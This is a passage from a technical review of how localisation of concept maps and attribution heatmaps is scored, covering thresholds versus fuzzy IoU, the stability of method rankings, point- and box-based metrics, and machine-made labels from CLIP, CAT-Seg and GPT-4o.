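| Replace each value by its rank, from 0.1 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

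Dividing by the total follows from treating a map as a distribution. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) borrows its metrics from research on predicting where people look in an image, and some of those metrics treat both maps as continuous distributions.

Rescaling a heatmap can change its fuzzy IoU even when it keeps 0 and 1 fixed and preserves the order of the values. Fuzzy IoU pools over all thresholds, and stretching one range of values gives the thresholds in that range more weight. A very steep rescaling gives nearly all the weight to a single threshold and turns the heatmap almost into a mask. Against a yes-or-no annotation, a map's fuzzy score can therefore range from its lowest IoU at any threshold to its highest. For both A and B, the range is 0.25 to 1.

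A fuzzy metric requires choosing a scale for the heatmap instead of a threshold, and that choice can affect the score just as much. Scaling is arguably worse in one respect, because papers normally report a threshold but may not mention a scaling step in the software.

The objection doesn't apply when both maps share a meaningful scale. In *Quantifying the Consistency and Characterizing the Confidence of Coronal Holes*, Grajeda, Boucheron and colleagues (2023) use the min/max formula to compare maps of dark regions in the Sun's outer atmosphere. One procedure produces all the maps, and each pixel's value expresses confidence that the pixel belongs to such a region, so 0.6 means the same thing in every map. A concept map and a human annotation are produced differently, so the same value may not mean the same thing in both.

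### Can calibration or ranks fix the scale?

An evaluator could calibrate the activations on a set of annotated images by replacing each one with the share of pixels at that activation that lie inside the concept. For the concept "leg", a calibrated value of 0.2 would mean that one in five pixels with the original activation is part of a leg. Halving all the raw activations would not change the calibrated values, because the evaluator would refit the conversion.

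Calibration answers the complaint about units well, but it requires scarce annotation masks. It also yields a frequency rather than a degree of membership, so a value of 0.5 may mean that half of such pixels are entirely leg and the other half are not leg at all. Calibration can also lower a map's fuzzy IoU. In the flat map over the whole nuthatch, for example, the legs fill 2 of 12 equally bright cells. If other photographs look similar, calibration will lower all 12 cells to 0.17. Each value then matches how often cells with that response belong to the legs, but the map's score against the leg mask falls from 0.17 to 0.09.

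Wang, Ning and Blaschko saw a related effect in training. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, adding their loss to the usual one raised the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy from 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points. Near boundaries, the gap grew from 16 to 31 points, and blurring the labels reduced it only to 21. A measure that covers the confidence given to every class, not just the top one, improved slightly. A score that rewards exaggerated confidence is poorly suited to calibrated values.

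Ranks need no annotations. Replacing each value by its position in the order removes the dependence on scale, just as cutting at the top n per cent of pixels does for Kuroki and Yamasaki. The price is again that the score ignores the strength of the response, which was the main reason for using a soft metric. The concept's size also dominates the result. For a concept that covers a share c of a large image, a perfect ordering scores

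(2c − c²) / (1 + c²),

and an unrelated map about c/(1 + c). At 5 per cent these are 0.10 and 0.05, so ranked fuzzy IoU would need the kind of correction for ideal and random maps that Kuroki and Yamasaki apply in NRA.

The remaining option is to accept that the scale is arbitrary and report scores on several scales. If one method beats another on raw values, square roots and squares, the result is more convincing than any single score. Karagoz and colleagues similarly recommend using soft and hard metrics together and reporting how stable the hard ones are across thresholds. (A later section covers their experiment on how often the two versions disagree.) They ask for the stability analysis only for hard metrics, but soft IoU needs it too, because rescaling the map can change the score. A plot of ordinary IoU against the threshold shows the range of fuzzy scores that rescaling could produce.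 If the curve is nearly flat, the scale hardly matters, but if it swings from 0.25 to 1, a single fuzzy score mostly reflects the choice of scale.

Human judgement could in principle show which scale is right, if people consistently prefer the maps that one version of the metric scores highest. No concept-explanation study appears to have tried this with a fuzzy metric. Concept researchers still mostly threshold their maps before scoring them. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) measures the IoU between an activated area and a box, and Aysel and colleagues apply a threshold before checking whether the highlighted region contains a body part's centre point. Karagoz and colleagues, who do use soft metrics, caution that a high alignment score doesn't establish that an explanation is useful to people. A study with human raters would also have to fix the colour scale of the heatmaps,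 because raters would judge the displayed colours rather than the underlying values.

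## How much do rankings of methods depend on these choices?

The choice of threshold can change which explanation method scores best, because a new threshold doesn't shift every method's score by the same amount. The best evidence for this comes from class heatmaps. Thresholds work the same way on concept maps, although the best-scoring methods may differ.

### Seven methods on skin lesions

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained a ResNet to tell melanomas from other skin lesions and used seven methods to make heatmaps for 500 test photographs in which the lesions had been outlined. Four of the methods were variants of Integrated Gradients, which in its basic ("vanilla") form adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The other three were XRAI, which pools such pixel values into regions; LIME, which hides random sets of regions and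 fits a linear model to the changes in the classifier's output; and Grad-CAM.

Aksoy scaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and computed IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. The table shows three of these, with the area under the IoU curve:

| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
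| SmoothGrad IG | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Blur IG | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| Guided IG | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Vanilla IG | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Its IoU doesn't change, but the methods ranked above it drop below it as the threshold rises. XRAI ranks first at the two lower thresholds and on the area.

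Aksoy attributes LIME's constant score to its use of regions, but regions with different weights would drop out of the mask one by one as the threshold rose, changing the IoU. The constant IoU suggests that LIME's heatmaps contained only zeros and ones, probably because an earlier step had turned the weights into a mask by keeping a certain number of regions. That number would then have acted as a threshold that the experiment did not vary. If so, Aksoy's claim that LIME is the only method that can be measured reliably with a single threshold seems too generous.

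Without LIME, the ranking is much more stable. XRAI is first and vanilla IG last at all three thresholds. Only two pairs change places: SmoothGrad IG with Grad-CAM, and Guided IG with Blur IG. Neither pair differed significantly on the area.

### What "over 200 percentage points" means

Aksoy's headline finding is that the choice of threshold can alter rankings by "over 200 percentage points". A ranking can't change by percentage points, and the figure actually comes from comparing each method's IoU with its own area:

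relative difference = (area − IoU at the threshold) / IoU at the threshold.

For vanilla IG this is −33 per cent at a threshold of 0.3 and +203 per cent at 0.7, a swing of 236 percentage points. The swing reflects a fall in IoU from 0.090 to 0.020. But vanilla IG was last at both thresholds, so the method with the largest swing did not change rank.

The percentages also have a scaling problem, because the area formula does not divide by the width of the threshold range, which is 0.9. A method with a constant IoU of c therefore gets an area of 0.9c. LIME's IoU is 0.1565 at every threshold, so its area is 0.1409, and the two appear to differ by 10 per cent. Dividing the areas by 0.9 would turn them into average IoUs, 0.205 for XRAI and 0.157 for LIME, without changing the ranking or XRAI's 31 per cent lead.

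The area, which Aksoy describes as a threshold-free measure that removes the bias, avoids the need to pick one threshold. But as in the ten-cell example, rescaling the heatmaps' values could still make XRAI's lead larger or smaller.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

Kendall's τ is a better summary of how far two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of methods and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree among n methods, with no ties,

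τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The measure is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses it to check whether an explanation still ranks a model's input features in the same order after a small change to the input.

Aksoy's seven methods make 21 pairs. Calculated from the published scores, τ is 0.71 between the rankings at thresholds 0.3 and 0.5, 0.81 between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.52 between 0.3 and 0.7.

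Lesion size affects the ranking even more. Aksoy also reports the area separately for small, medium and large lesions. Blur IG falls from second on small lesions to sixth on large ones, while Grad-CAM rises from sixth to third. The small-lesion and large-lesion rankings have a τ of only 0.24. XRAI is first and vanilla IG last in every group, but the order of the five methods between them almost reverses from small to large lesions.

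Aksoy reports that Grad-CAM's score is 269 per cent higher on large lesions than on small ones. Some of this increase arises because large lesions overlap more with any mask by chance. Small lesions fill at most 7 per cent of the image, and large ones at least 14 per cent. An unrelated mask covering a fifth of the image would have an IoU of about 0.05 with a lesion filling 7 per cent, and 0.09 with one filling 14 per cent. Blur IG scores 0.096 on both small and large lesions, so relative to chance it may do worse on the large ones.

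Concept datasets mix concepts of very different sizes, from beaks to walls, so a ranking of concept-map methods could depend heavily on which concepts the dataset contains. A single average over all the concepts would hide this dependence.

### Three thresholding rules

Tuning the threshold for each method does not settle the ranking either, because the result depends on the kind of threshold. An early sign of this came from Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They used class heatmaps to draw boxes around the main object in about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and counted an error when a box's IoU with the true box was too low. They tried three rules for cutting the heatmap:

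- Keep values above a fixed level, after scaling the heatmap to run from 0 to 1.
- Keep the highest values that together make up a set share of the heatmap's total.
- Keep values above a set multiple of the heatmap's mean.

For each method and rule, they chose the best setting on separate images. Six methods have results under all three rules, shown here as error rates in per cent:

| Method | Fixed level | Share of total | Multiple of mean |
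|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 50.2 | 47.0 | 42.0 |
| Occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 |

The learned mask is Fong and Vedaldi's method, which searches for the smallest region whose blurring makes the class score drop sharply. It ranks first, second or fourth depending on the rule, though its error rate hardly changes. Guided backpropagation's error rate falls by 8 percentage points between the first rule and the third, and τ between the rankings under those two rules is only 0.33. With so many photographs, random variation in each error rate is only about 0.2 points, far too little to explain most of these changes.

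Fong and Vedaldi published all three columns and pointed out that the rules affect each method differently. If they had reported only the fixed level, their own method would have ranked first.

### Soft scores against hard scores

Karagoz and colleagues vary more of the evaluation at once. They describe an evaluation as a configuration of five choices: the explanation method, the form of annotation, the metric, whether the metric is soft or hard and, for a hard metric, the threshold. On this view, an alignment score depends on the whole configuration, so a paper that reports only the metric's name omits much of what produced the score.

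Karagoz's team first described the class heatmaps of 15 methods without using any annotations. They measured what share of each map's strongest values lay along the edge of the highlighted area, and how scattered those values were. Grad-CAM and related methods consistently gave compact regions, while some gradient methods behaved differently on different datasets. For the main comparison, the team chose four methods with contrasting maps: Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and saliency, which is the size of the plain gradient.

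The four datasets were drawings of two-dimensional shapes, volumes containing three-dimensional shapes, brain MRI slices and chest CT scans. From each region mask, the researchers derived a boundary, a box and a small marker at the centre. They then scored every heatmap by IoU, the pointing game, mass inside and the Hausdorff distance, each in a soft and a hard version. The hard versions kept the top 10 per cent of values.

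To combine the four metrics, they converted each score to a z-score (the number of standard deviations above or below the mean) and averaged the results. For each explanation method, they then ranked the four forms of annotation, once by soft scores and once by hard scores. The average τ between the two rankings was 0.67 for the two-dimensional shapes, 0.42 for both the brain scans and the three-dimensional shapes, and −0.17 for the chest scans. Switching between soft and hard scores changed the top form of annotation for one method with the two-dimensional shapes, one with the brain scans, two with the three-dimensional shapes, and three with the chest scans.

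These figures concern which form of annotation suits each explanation method, not which method is best. "Suits" is relative here, because for every form of annotation the four methods' average z-scores add up to zero, so each score depends on how the other three methods did. For example, the boundary ranks first for Guided Grad-CAM on the brain scans because that is the annotation on which it outperforms the other methods by the most, though its maps might still overlap better with the boxes.

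The published z-scores also show how the methods themselves rank. With region masks, the orders from best to worst are:

| Dataset | Soft scores | Hard scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2D shapes | Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, saliency | The same |
| Brain scans | Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM, saliency, Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| 3D shapes | Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, saliency | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, saliency |
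| Chest scans | Saliency, Integrated Gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM | Saliency, Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients |

Averaged over all four forms of annotation, τ between the soft and hard rankings of methods is 0.83 for the two-dimensional shapes, 0.58 for the brain scans, 0.42 for the chest scans and 0.17 for the three-dimensional shapes. The rankings are therefore least stable on the three-dimensional shapes, not the chest scans. On the three-dimensional shapes with box annotations, Integrated Gradients falls from first place to last.

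Some of the disagreement between soft and hard scores may come from the formula for the soft Hausdorff distance rather than from thresholding. This metric makes up a quarter of the soft average and, as the previous section explained, improves when a heatmap is dimmer. On the chest scans, with region or boundary annotations, it was the metric on which Integrated Gradients did best relative to the other methods.

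The small number of methods is a more basic limit. A high τ on one dataset is weak evidence of stability, because two random orderings of four methods have a τ of 0.67 or more one time in six. Adding a fifth method would also change all the z-scores. Karagoz and colleagues repeated the soft analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the images and found it mostly stable, though less so for the chest scans, only 50 of which had annotations. Resampling images cannot show what would happen with different methods.

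### How the metrics respond to the threshold

Karagoz and colleagues also computed the hard metrics at ten thresholds, from the top 1 per cent of values to all of them. Pointing scores hardly changed, IoU and mass inside changed moderately, and the Hausdorff distance changed most. The pointing game is stable because every threshold keeps the highest value, so its stability is not evidence that it measures localisation better.

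Their definition of a stable range also doesn't help an evaluator choose a threshold. It counts a score as stable once the score stays close to its value at the last threshold, where the mask covers the whole image and every method has the same IoU. With region masks on the two-dimensional shapes, Grad-CAM's IoU became stable only when the mask covered 90 per cent of the image, and by then the heatmap barely affected the score.

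Karagoz and colleagues recommend reporting threshold stability, using soft and hard scores together, and matching the metric to the shape of the heatmaps. They suggest overlap scores and region masks for compact maps, and pointing or mass scores for maps that are diffuse or follow edges. Matching the metric to the maps is reasonable when studying one method but risky when comparing several. A "striped wing" map may be diffuse because the method failed to find the wing, and switching to a metric that doesn't measure coverage would hide the failure.

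The form of annotation can also make one method appear better than the others. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks. Grad-CAM and a close variant had the best pointing scores against boxes on convolutional networks and most transformers. Measuring attribution mass inside pixel-level masks showed that this lead largely reflected a box score close to its ceiling. Because the comparison changed both the annotation and the metric, it cannot show how much each contributed. Rankings from convolutional networks also did not reliably carry over to transformers in this benchmark.

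### Evidence from concept maps

For concept maps themselves, the closest thing to a test of ranking stability comes from Kuroki and Yamasaki, who scored the same maps in several ways. Besides Broden, they used ImageNet-S, which adds object outlines to ImageNet photographs. Their results for two ResNets were:

| Network | Method | Mass inside | NRA | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | CE-FAM | 0.619 | 0.614 | 0.744 |
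| ResNet, 50 layers | CLIP-Dissect | 0.614 | 0.588 | 0.662 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | WWW | 0.625 | 0.595 | 0.674 |
| ResNet, 18 layers | CE-FAM | 0.528 | 0.492 | 0.531 |
| ResNet, 18 layers | CLIP-Dissect | 0.504 | 0.563 | 0.260 |
| ResNet, 18 layers | WWW | 0.503 | 0.527 | 0.138 |

On the smaller network, CE-FAM ranks first on mass inside and hit rate but last on NRA. On the larger one, WWW ranks first on mass inside and CE-FAM ranks first on the other two metrics. The choice of metric matters less on a vision transformer, where CE-FAM ranks first on all three by wide margins.

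As on Broden, the hit rate is the only score that counts the concepts that CLIP-Dissect and WWW matched to no channel, which probably explains much of CE-FAM's large lead on that score. Mass inside and NRA both leave out the same concepts, so the omission doesn't by itself explain the reversals between them.

Other concept research varies a threshold without testing whether the ranking of methods changes. Tokas and colleagues varied a threshold only for their own method, and La Rosa and colleagues only for channel labels. Network Dissection ranked networks rather than methods, and its ranking stayed stable under different minimum IoUs, not different heatmap thresholds.

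No study appears to have measured how well rankings of concept-map methods agree when the threshold, scaling and metric vary but the images and concepts stay the same. Such a study would need more than three or four methods, a rule for counting missing maps, and separate results for small and large concepts.

The rankings might be more stable than Aksoy's if all the methods combined channels from the same layer, because their maps would have similar ranges of values and similarly blurred edges. Comparisons between channel maps and maps made from pixel gradients would probably be less stable, especially for parts as small as a bird's leg.

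## What can be measured with only points, boxes or machine-made labels?

Points and boxes are cheaper to annotate than outlines, and a model can label a whole dataset with no annotators at all. Researchers have built localisation scores on all three kinds of label. A point or a box can show that a concept map is in the wrong place, but it gives little information about whether the map has the right extent. Some scores based on points or boxes are perfect even when the map covers the whole image. Machine-made labels cover far more concepts, but the labelling model may make the same mistakes as the model under test.

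### Is the concept in the image?

A location score means little for a concept that isn't there, so Aysel and colleagues begin with a concept existence metric. It takes the l concepts that contributed most to the predicted species (score times weight) and gives the share of them that are present:

existence = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_l) / l,

where e_j is 1 if the j-th largest contributor is present in the image and 0 if not.

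The top concept by contribution was present in only 55 per cent of the photographs that the classifier got right, and in 49 per cent of the whole test set. When Aysel's team ranked concepts by score alone, ignoring the weights, the top concept was present in 85 per cent of the correctly classified photographs. They still reasonably prefer the ranking by contribution, because the weights determine how much each score affects the prediction.

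Some of the gap between 85 and 55 per cent may come from concepts that count towards a species because they are absent. Suppose "white throat" gets a negative score on a black-throated bird and also has a negative weight for that bird's species. The product is positive, so the concept can top the list because the throat is not white. This may have happened with the American redstart. The classifier's arithmetic would then be sensible, but a person who reads "white throat" in the explanation would still be misled. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* leaves concepts with negative scores out of a similar test, which seems better.

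The labels are also unreliable. Saralajew and colleagues found that CUB's per-image and per-species labels agree on only about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a concept that the species label marks as absent. An evaluator who uses the species labels will therefore count some visible concepts as missing.

### Does the bright region contain the point?

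For location, Aysel and colleagues use CUB's part points. Their concept location metric is

location = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_l) / l,

where h_j is 1 if the point for the j-th concept's body part lies in the brightest region of that concept's map. The region always has a fixed size, which they set to 1/12, 1/4 or 1/2 of the image. (The twelfth comes from the 12 body parts.)

A fixed size has a real advantage, because a map can't improve its score by spreading out. It also makes the chance level easy to work out, though Aysel and colleagues don't report one. A region placed at random contains the point about as often as its share of the image. The last column shows how much of the distance from chance to a perfect score the maps covered:

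| Region kept | Point inside, top concept | Random region | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the image | 13.3% | 8.3% | 5% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% | 11% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% | 18% |

Even this makes the maps look better than they are, because the birds tend to be near the centre of the photograph. If a bird's box fills half of the image and its part points are spread evenly across the box, any region inside the box would contain the point 17, 50 and 100 per cent of the time at the three sizes. The real maps scored below all three figures, so under these assumptions they did worse than maps that only locate the bird.

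The metric probably lowers scores unfairly because its formula, as printed, tests the map of every top concept, including concepts that are not in the image. A black throat still has a throat point, so the metric penalises a "white throat" map for missing that point, even though there is no white throat in the image. About half of the top concepts are absent, so this could affect the scores considerably. A simple fix is to test location only for concepts that pass the existence test.

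A hit is also weak evidence that a map is precise. A twelfth of the image may contain a bird's whole head, so a map that highlights the whole head can score a hit for each of "hooked beak", "blue crown" and "white throat".

### How far is the peak from the point?

In their audit, Saralajew and colleagues use the same kind of annotation differently. They measure the distance from the map's highest value to the part point and count a hit if it is below a tolerance. The test uses their network of 33-pixel patches, so each peak corresponds to a known piece of the image. They trained this network once on the species labels and once on the per-image labels. They cropped each photograph around the bird and scaled it to 224 by 224 pixels.

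The table shows the share of hits at several tolerances, with each tolerance given as a fraction of the crop's side. For comparison, the last column shows the chance that two points placed at random in a square are within that tolerance of each other.

| Tolerance | In pixels | Species labels | Per-image labels | Two random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 34 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
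| 0.30 | 67 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 112 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

The 0.95 in the bottom row is weaker evidence that the peaks are at least on the bird than Saralajew and colleagues take it to be. A rule that always points at the centre of the crop would hit every part at this tolerance except those in the corners, where birds have few parts.

The stricter settings are more informative, but readers should check how a paper defines the tolerance. The audit describes it as a fraction of the diagonal of the bird's box, but its formula divides by 224, the side length of the crop in pixels. If the box filled the crop, using the diagonal would raise the tolerance at 0.15 from 34 to 48 pixels and double the area that counts as a hit.

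At 0.15, the two networks look similar overall (0.42 and 0.48). Splitting the result by body part gives a very different picture:

| Body part | Species labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The network trained on species labels places almost every concept on the head. This is right for "hooked beak" and wrong for "striped wing", so its average depends mostly on how many of the concepts concern the head. It would have ranked first on a benchmark with more beak and crown concepts.

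The audit also includes a test that avoids this problem. It pairs concepts that share an attribute but belong to different parts, such as a white crown and a white belly, and checks whether each map's peak is nearer to its own part than to the other. If both maps peak in the same place, one is right and the other is wrong. Maps that peak in the same place regardless of the part named therefore score 0.5, and neither a bias towards heads nor birds being centred in the image can raise that score. The networks scored 0.519 with species labels and 0.569 with per-image labels. These results seem to merit more attention than the headline scores because they show how little either network distinguishes one part from another.

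Ranking the two networks by concept accuracy would have reversed their order. The network with the better localisation predicted 75 per cent of its concept labels correctly, and the other predicted 90 per cent, with each tested on its own kind of label.

The audit covers only concepts that were present, that the annotator was fairly sure of, that the model predicted, and whose part was visible. It therefore leaves out false detections. It also leaves out standard bottleneck models, since their features mix information from the whole image and don't give comparable maps. Restricting the model to small patches changes it a lot. A simple classifier could recover the species from the concept scores 72 per cent of the time with an ordinary ResNet, but only 43 per cent with the patch-based network.

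### A fixed box around the peak

An earlier benchmark, *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024), does include standard models. It makes a map for each concept with a variant of Grad-CAM, draws a 90-by-90-pixel box around the map's peak, and checks whether the annotated part lies inside the box. The concept trustworthiness score is the share of images that pass, averaged over the concepts. This is a pointing game with a margin of 45 pixels on each side.

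Ordinary concept bottleneck models scored between 18.9 and 26.2 per cent on five convolutional networks and between 11.7 and 13.7 per cent on three transformers. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the learned concepts are untrustworthy, but they don't compare the scores with chance. If the crops are 224 pixels wide, the usual size for these networks, a randomly placed peak would score about 13 per cent, so the transformers' maps did no better than chance.

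The cause is less clear. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, so a poor map from a transformer may reflect Grad-CAM rather than the model. Huang and colleagues' own model, which scored 42 to 71 per cent, produces its own maps instead of using Grad-CAM. Its training also pulls together the map centres of concepts that belong to the same body part and pushes the others apart. The training uses no part locations, but it does use information about which concepts share a part, and it optimises something very close to what the score measures. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to this benchmark.

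### Recall and precision under other names

Several scores for points and boxes are familiar quantities with new names. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* cuts each Grad-CAM map at half its maximum and compares the remaining region A with a part's annotated point and box B. Inclusion is the share of concepts whose region contains the point. REP is

REP = |A ∩ B| / |B|,

which is recall. Inclusion is also a kind of recall, measured at a single point. Neither subtracts anything for highlighting too much.

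Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, worried about the opposite error. To stop large regions from inflating the score, they introduced Compact IoU, which divides the overlap by the area of the region alone:

Compact IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

This is precision, so missing most of the concept does not lower the score. Here B is an outline, but the formula works just as well with a box.

Two useless maps show what each score can miss. One is equally bright everywhere, and the other has a single bright pixel on the correct part. In the table, c is the share of the image that the annotated region covers.

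| Score | What it measures | Whole-image map | One-pixel map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept location metric | Point inside a region of fixed size | About the region's share of the image | About the same |
| Distance to the point | Peak near the point | Depends on how the software breaks ties | 1, if the pixel is near enough |
| Concept trustworthiness score | Peak near the point | Depends on how the software breaks ties | 1, if the pixel is near enough |
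| Inclusion | Recall at one point | 1 | 0, unless it hits the exact point |
| REP | Recall | 1 | Near 0 |
| Compact IoU | Precision | c | 1 |
| IoU | Both | c | Near 0 |

The difference matters in practice. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* compares its model with Label-free CBM, an earlier design that also gets its concept labels from CLIP. The researchers marked the parts in 300 images from each of several datasets, including one of animals and one of cars. If r is the REP and i is the IoU on one image, then the region's area is r/i + r − 1 times the area of the box. Applying this to the published averages gives a rough idea of how large the regions were and how precise:

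| Images | Model | Inclusion | REP | Mean IoU | Region ÷ box | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Label-free | 56.9% | 40.8% | 26.3% | 1.0 | 43% |
| Animals | Locality-aware | 82.4% | 70.1% | 28.6% | 2.1 | 33% |
| Cars | Label-free | 38.3% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 0.7 | 36% |
| Cars | Locality-aware | 71.6% | 53.2% | 30.4% | 1.3 | 42% |

On the animals, REP rises by 29 points while IoU barely changes. The new model's regions are about twice as large, so they cover more of each part and also more of the area outside it. On the cars, the improvement looks real, because recall and precision both rise.

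Zhang and colleagues' results have the same problem in reverse. They compared their model with an earlier one, CSS, on RIVAL-10, a dataset with outlines for 18 attributes. Their model scores higher on Compact IoU (44.6 per cent against 39.3) but lower on ordinary IoU for concepts (16.2 against 17.1). By the same sort of arithmetic, its recall was about 20 per cent and CSS's about 23. Zhang and colleagues write that their model surpasses the others when outlines are available, but for concept maps it does so only on precision.

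In both papers, the new model looks better on the one-sided score than on IoU. Reporting recall and precision side by side, under those names, would make this obvious.

Another drawback of a box is that much of it may not belong to the part. A leg 10 pixels wide and 60 long that leans at 45 degrees fills about a quarter of its box. A perfect map of that leg would have a REP and an IoU of 0.24, while a blob over the whole box would score 1 on both. If the leg stood upright, the perfect map would also score 1. Compact IoU doesn't penalise the perfect map, but it doesn't distinguish the map from the blob either.

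### Can a model name what is in a box?

A person still has to name what each point or box marks. Fernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested whether models that take both images and text could do the naming. They gave four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, cropped images that each had a box around one object or part. For two datasets, the models had to choose from a list of names. ADE20K has about 3,000 names, too many to list, so for that dataset the models answered with any single word, which software matched to the closest name.

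| Dataset | Objects named correctly | Parts named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal-Part | 62.2–88.6% | 15.5–51.1% |
| LIP (people) | 81.8–99.9% | 14.4–48.1% |
| ADE20K | 4.0–26.6% | 6.1–43.7% |

The high object scores on LIP mean little, because "person" is its only object class. On Pascal-Part, the models did well at choosing among 20 object classes. Parts were much harder, and concept localisation mostly depends on parts.

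The models' output also gave little warning of their mistakes. They could output "unknown", but the best one did so for only 3 per cent of the parts in Pascal-Part and named roughly 45 per cent of them wrongly, so discarding the "unknown" answers would hardly improve the labels. Enlarging the crops to 512 pixels raised the best model's accuracy on a sample of parts from 44 to 51 per cent.

These models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. A more lasting limit is that people drew the boxes, or the outlines used to make them. The experiment tests only whether models can name the parts, so an evaluator would still need a way to find them.

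### Can a segmentation model replace the annotators?

An open-vocabulary segmentation model assigns each pixel one concept from a list the user types. La Rosa and Gilpin used one such model, CAT-Seg, in place of human annotators, then searched as before for the logical formula of up to three concepts that best fits each range of a channel's values.

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two sources of masks on ADE20K, which has human annotations. For the highest range of values, the mean IoU was 0.079 with machine-made masks and 0.070 with human ones. For the lowest range, it was 0.212 and 0.219 respectively. They conclude that using machine-made masks doesn't significantly degrade explanation quality. But the two IoUs compare channels with different sets of masks. If the machine labels tanks as arcade machines, as it sometimes did, a channel that responds to tanks could closely match the "arcade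 machine" masks.

The labels are better evidence. From the weakest range of responses to the strongest, the two approaches shared 86, 91, 82, 70 and 56 per cent of the concepts in their formulas. Agreement was therefore lowest for the strongest responses, which most methods use to name a channel. Some of the differences are harmless, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others arose because the list had no word for the pattern the channel responded to. About 19 per cent of the concepts differed from their counterparts and rarely or never occurred in the same images as them, which is hard to explain as a difference in wording.

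A hundred people also rated the formulas from 1 to 5. On ADE20K, both sources scored 3.53 for how many of the concepts matched the highlighted areas. This is reassuring, though raters may accept any label that looks plausible.

The case for machine-made masks is strongest when no other masks are available. CUB has no outlines of its concepts, so La Rosa and Gilpin tried explaining a bird classifier with ADE20K's human annotations. This produced labels such as "pool table" and "car" for a network trained only on birds. Raters scored the relevance of the labels at 4.30 with machine-made masks of bird concepts and 1.51 with the ADE20K annotations, so having masks of the right concepts evidently matters more than having accurate outlines.

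### Can a language model judge whether a concept is present?

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* uses GPT-4o, a model that accepts images, to judge whether a bottleneck model's top concepts are present in the picture. The prompt instructs GPT-4o to "avoid being strict" and to count a concept as present when unsure. For example, a greyish-brown bird should pass for both "gray feather" and "brown feather". The paper justifies this leniency on the grounds that lenient answers vary less from run to run. The answers do seem repeatable, but that doesn't show they are accurate, since a judge that always answered yes would also be repeatable.

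On CUB, GPT-4o accepted 45, 68 and 77 per cent of the top concepts from three models. A separate test with CUB's own human labels gave 24, 55 and 63 per cent. The two tests used different lists of concepts, so GPT-4o's leniency may not explain the whole drop, but the models ranked in the same order in both. This suggests that GPT-4o is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any one of them is right.

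The judge's answers also affect the localisation scores, because the paper tests location only for concepts that GPT-4o accepted. Each time GPT-4o wrongly accepts a concept, the test includes a map for which no location is correct.

### When the labeller and the model make the same mistakes

Random mistakes in the labels lower every model's score, but mistakes that a model shares with the labeller can raise its score above that of a more accurate model. Suppose a labeller gives the right yes-or-no answer 80 per cent of the time. Model A learned its concepts from the same source as the labeller, is right 70 per cent of the time, and repeats all the labeller's mistakes. Model A and the labeller disagree on only 10 per cent of the answers, so A appears to be 90 per cent accurate. Model B is right 80 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the labeller's. Model B and the labeller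 agree when both are right (64 per cent) or both are wrong (4 per cent), so B appears to be only 68 per cent accurate.

This is a practical worry with CLIP, because label-free bottleneck models learn their concepts from it and CAT-Seg builds on it. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether CLIP's score for a concept depends on the concept being visible. They chose a concept typical of one class, then compared CLIP's scores for images of that class that show the concept, images of the same class that don't, and images of another class that never has it.

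| Dataset | Concept visible | Same class, not visible | Other class, not visible | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
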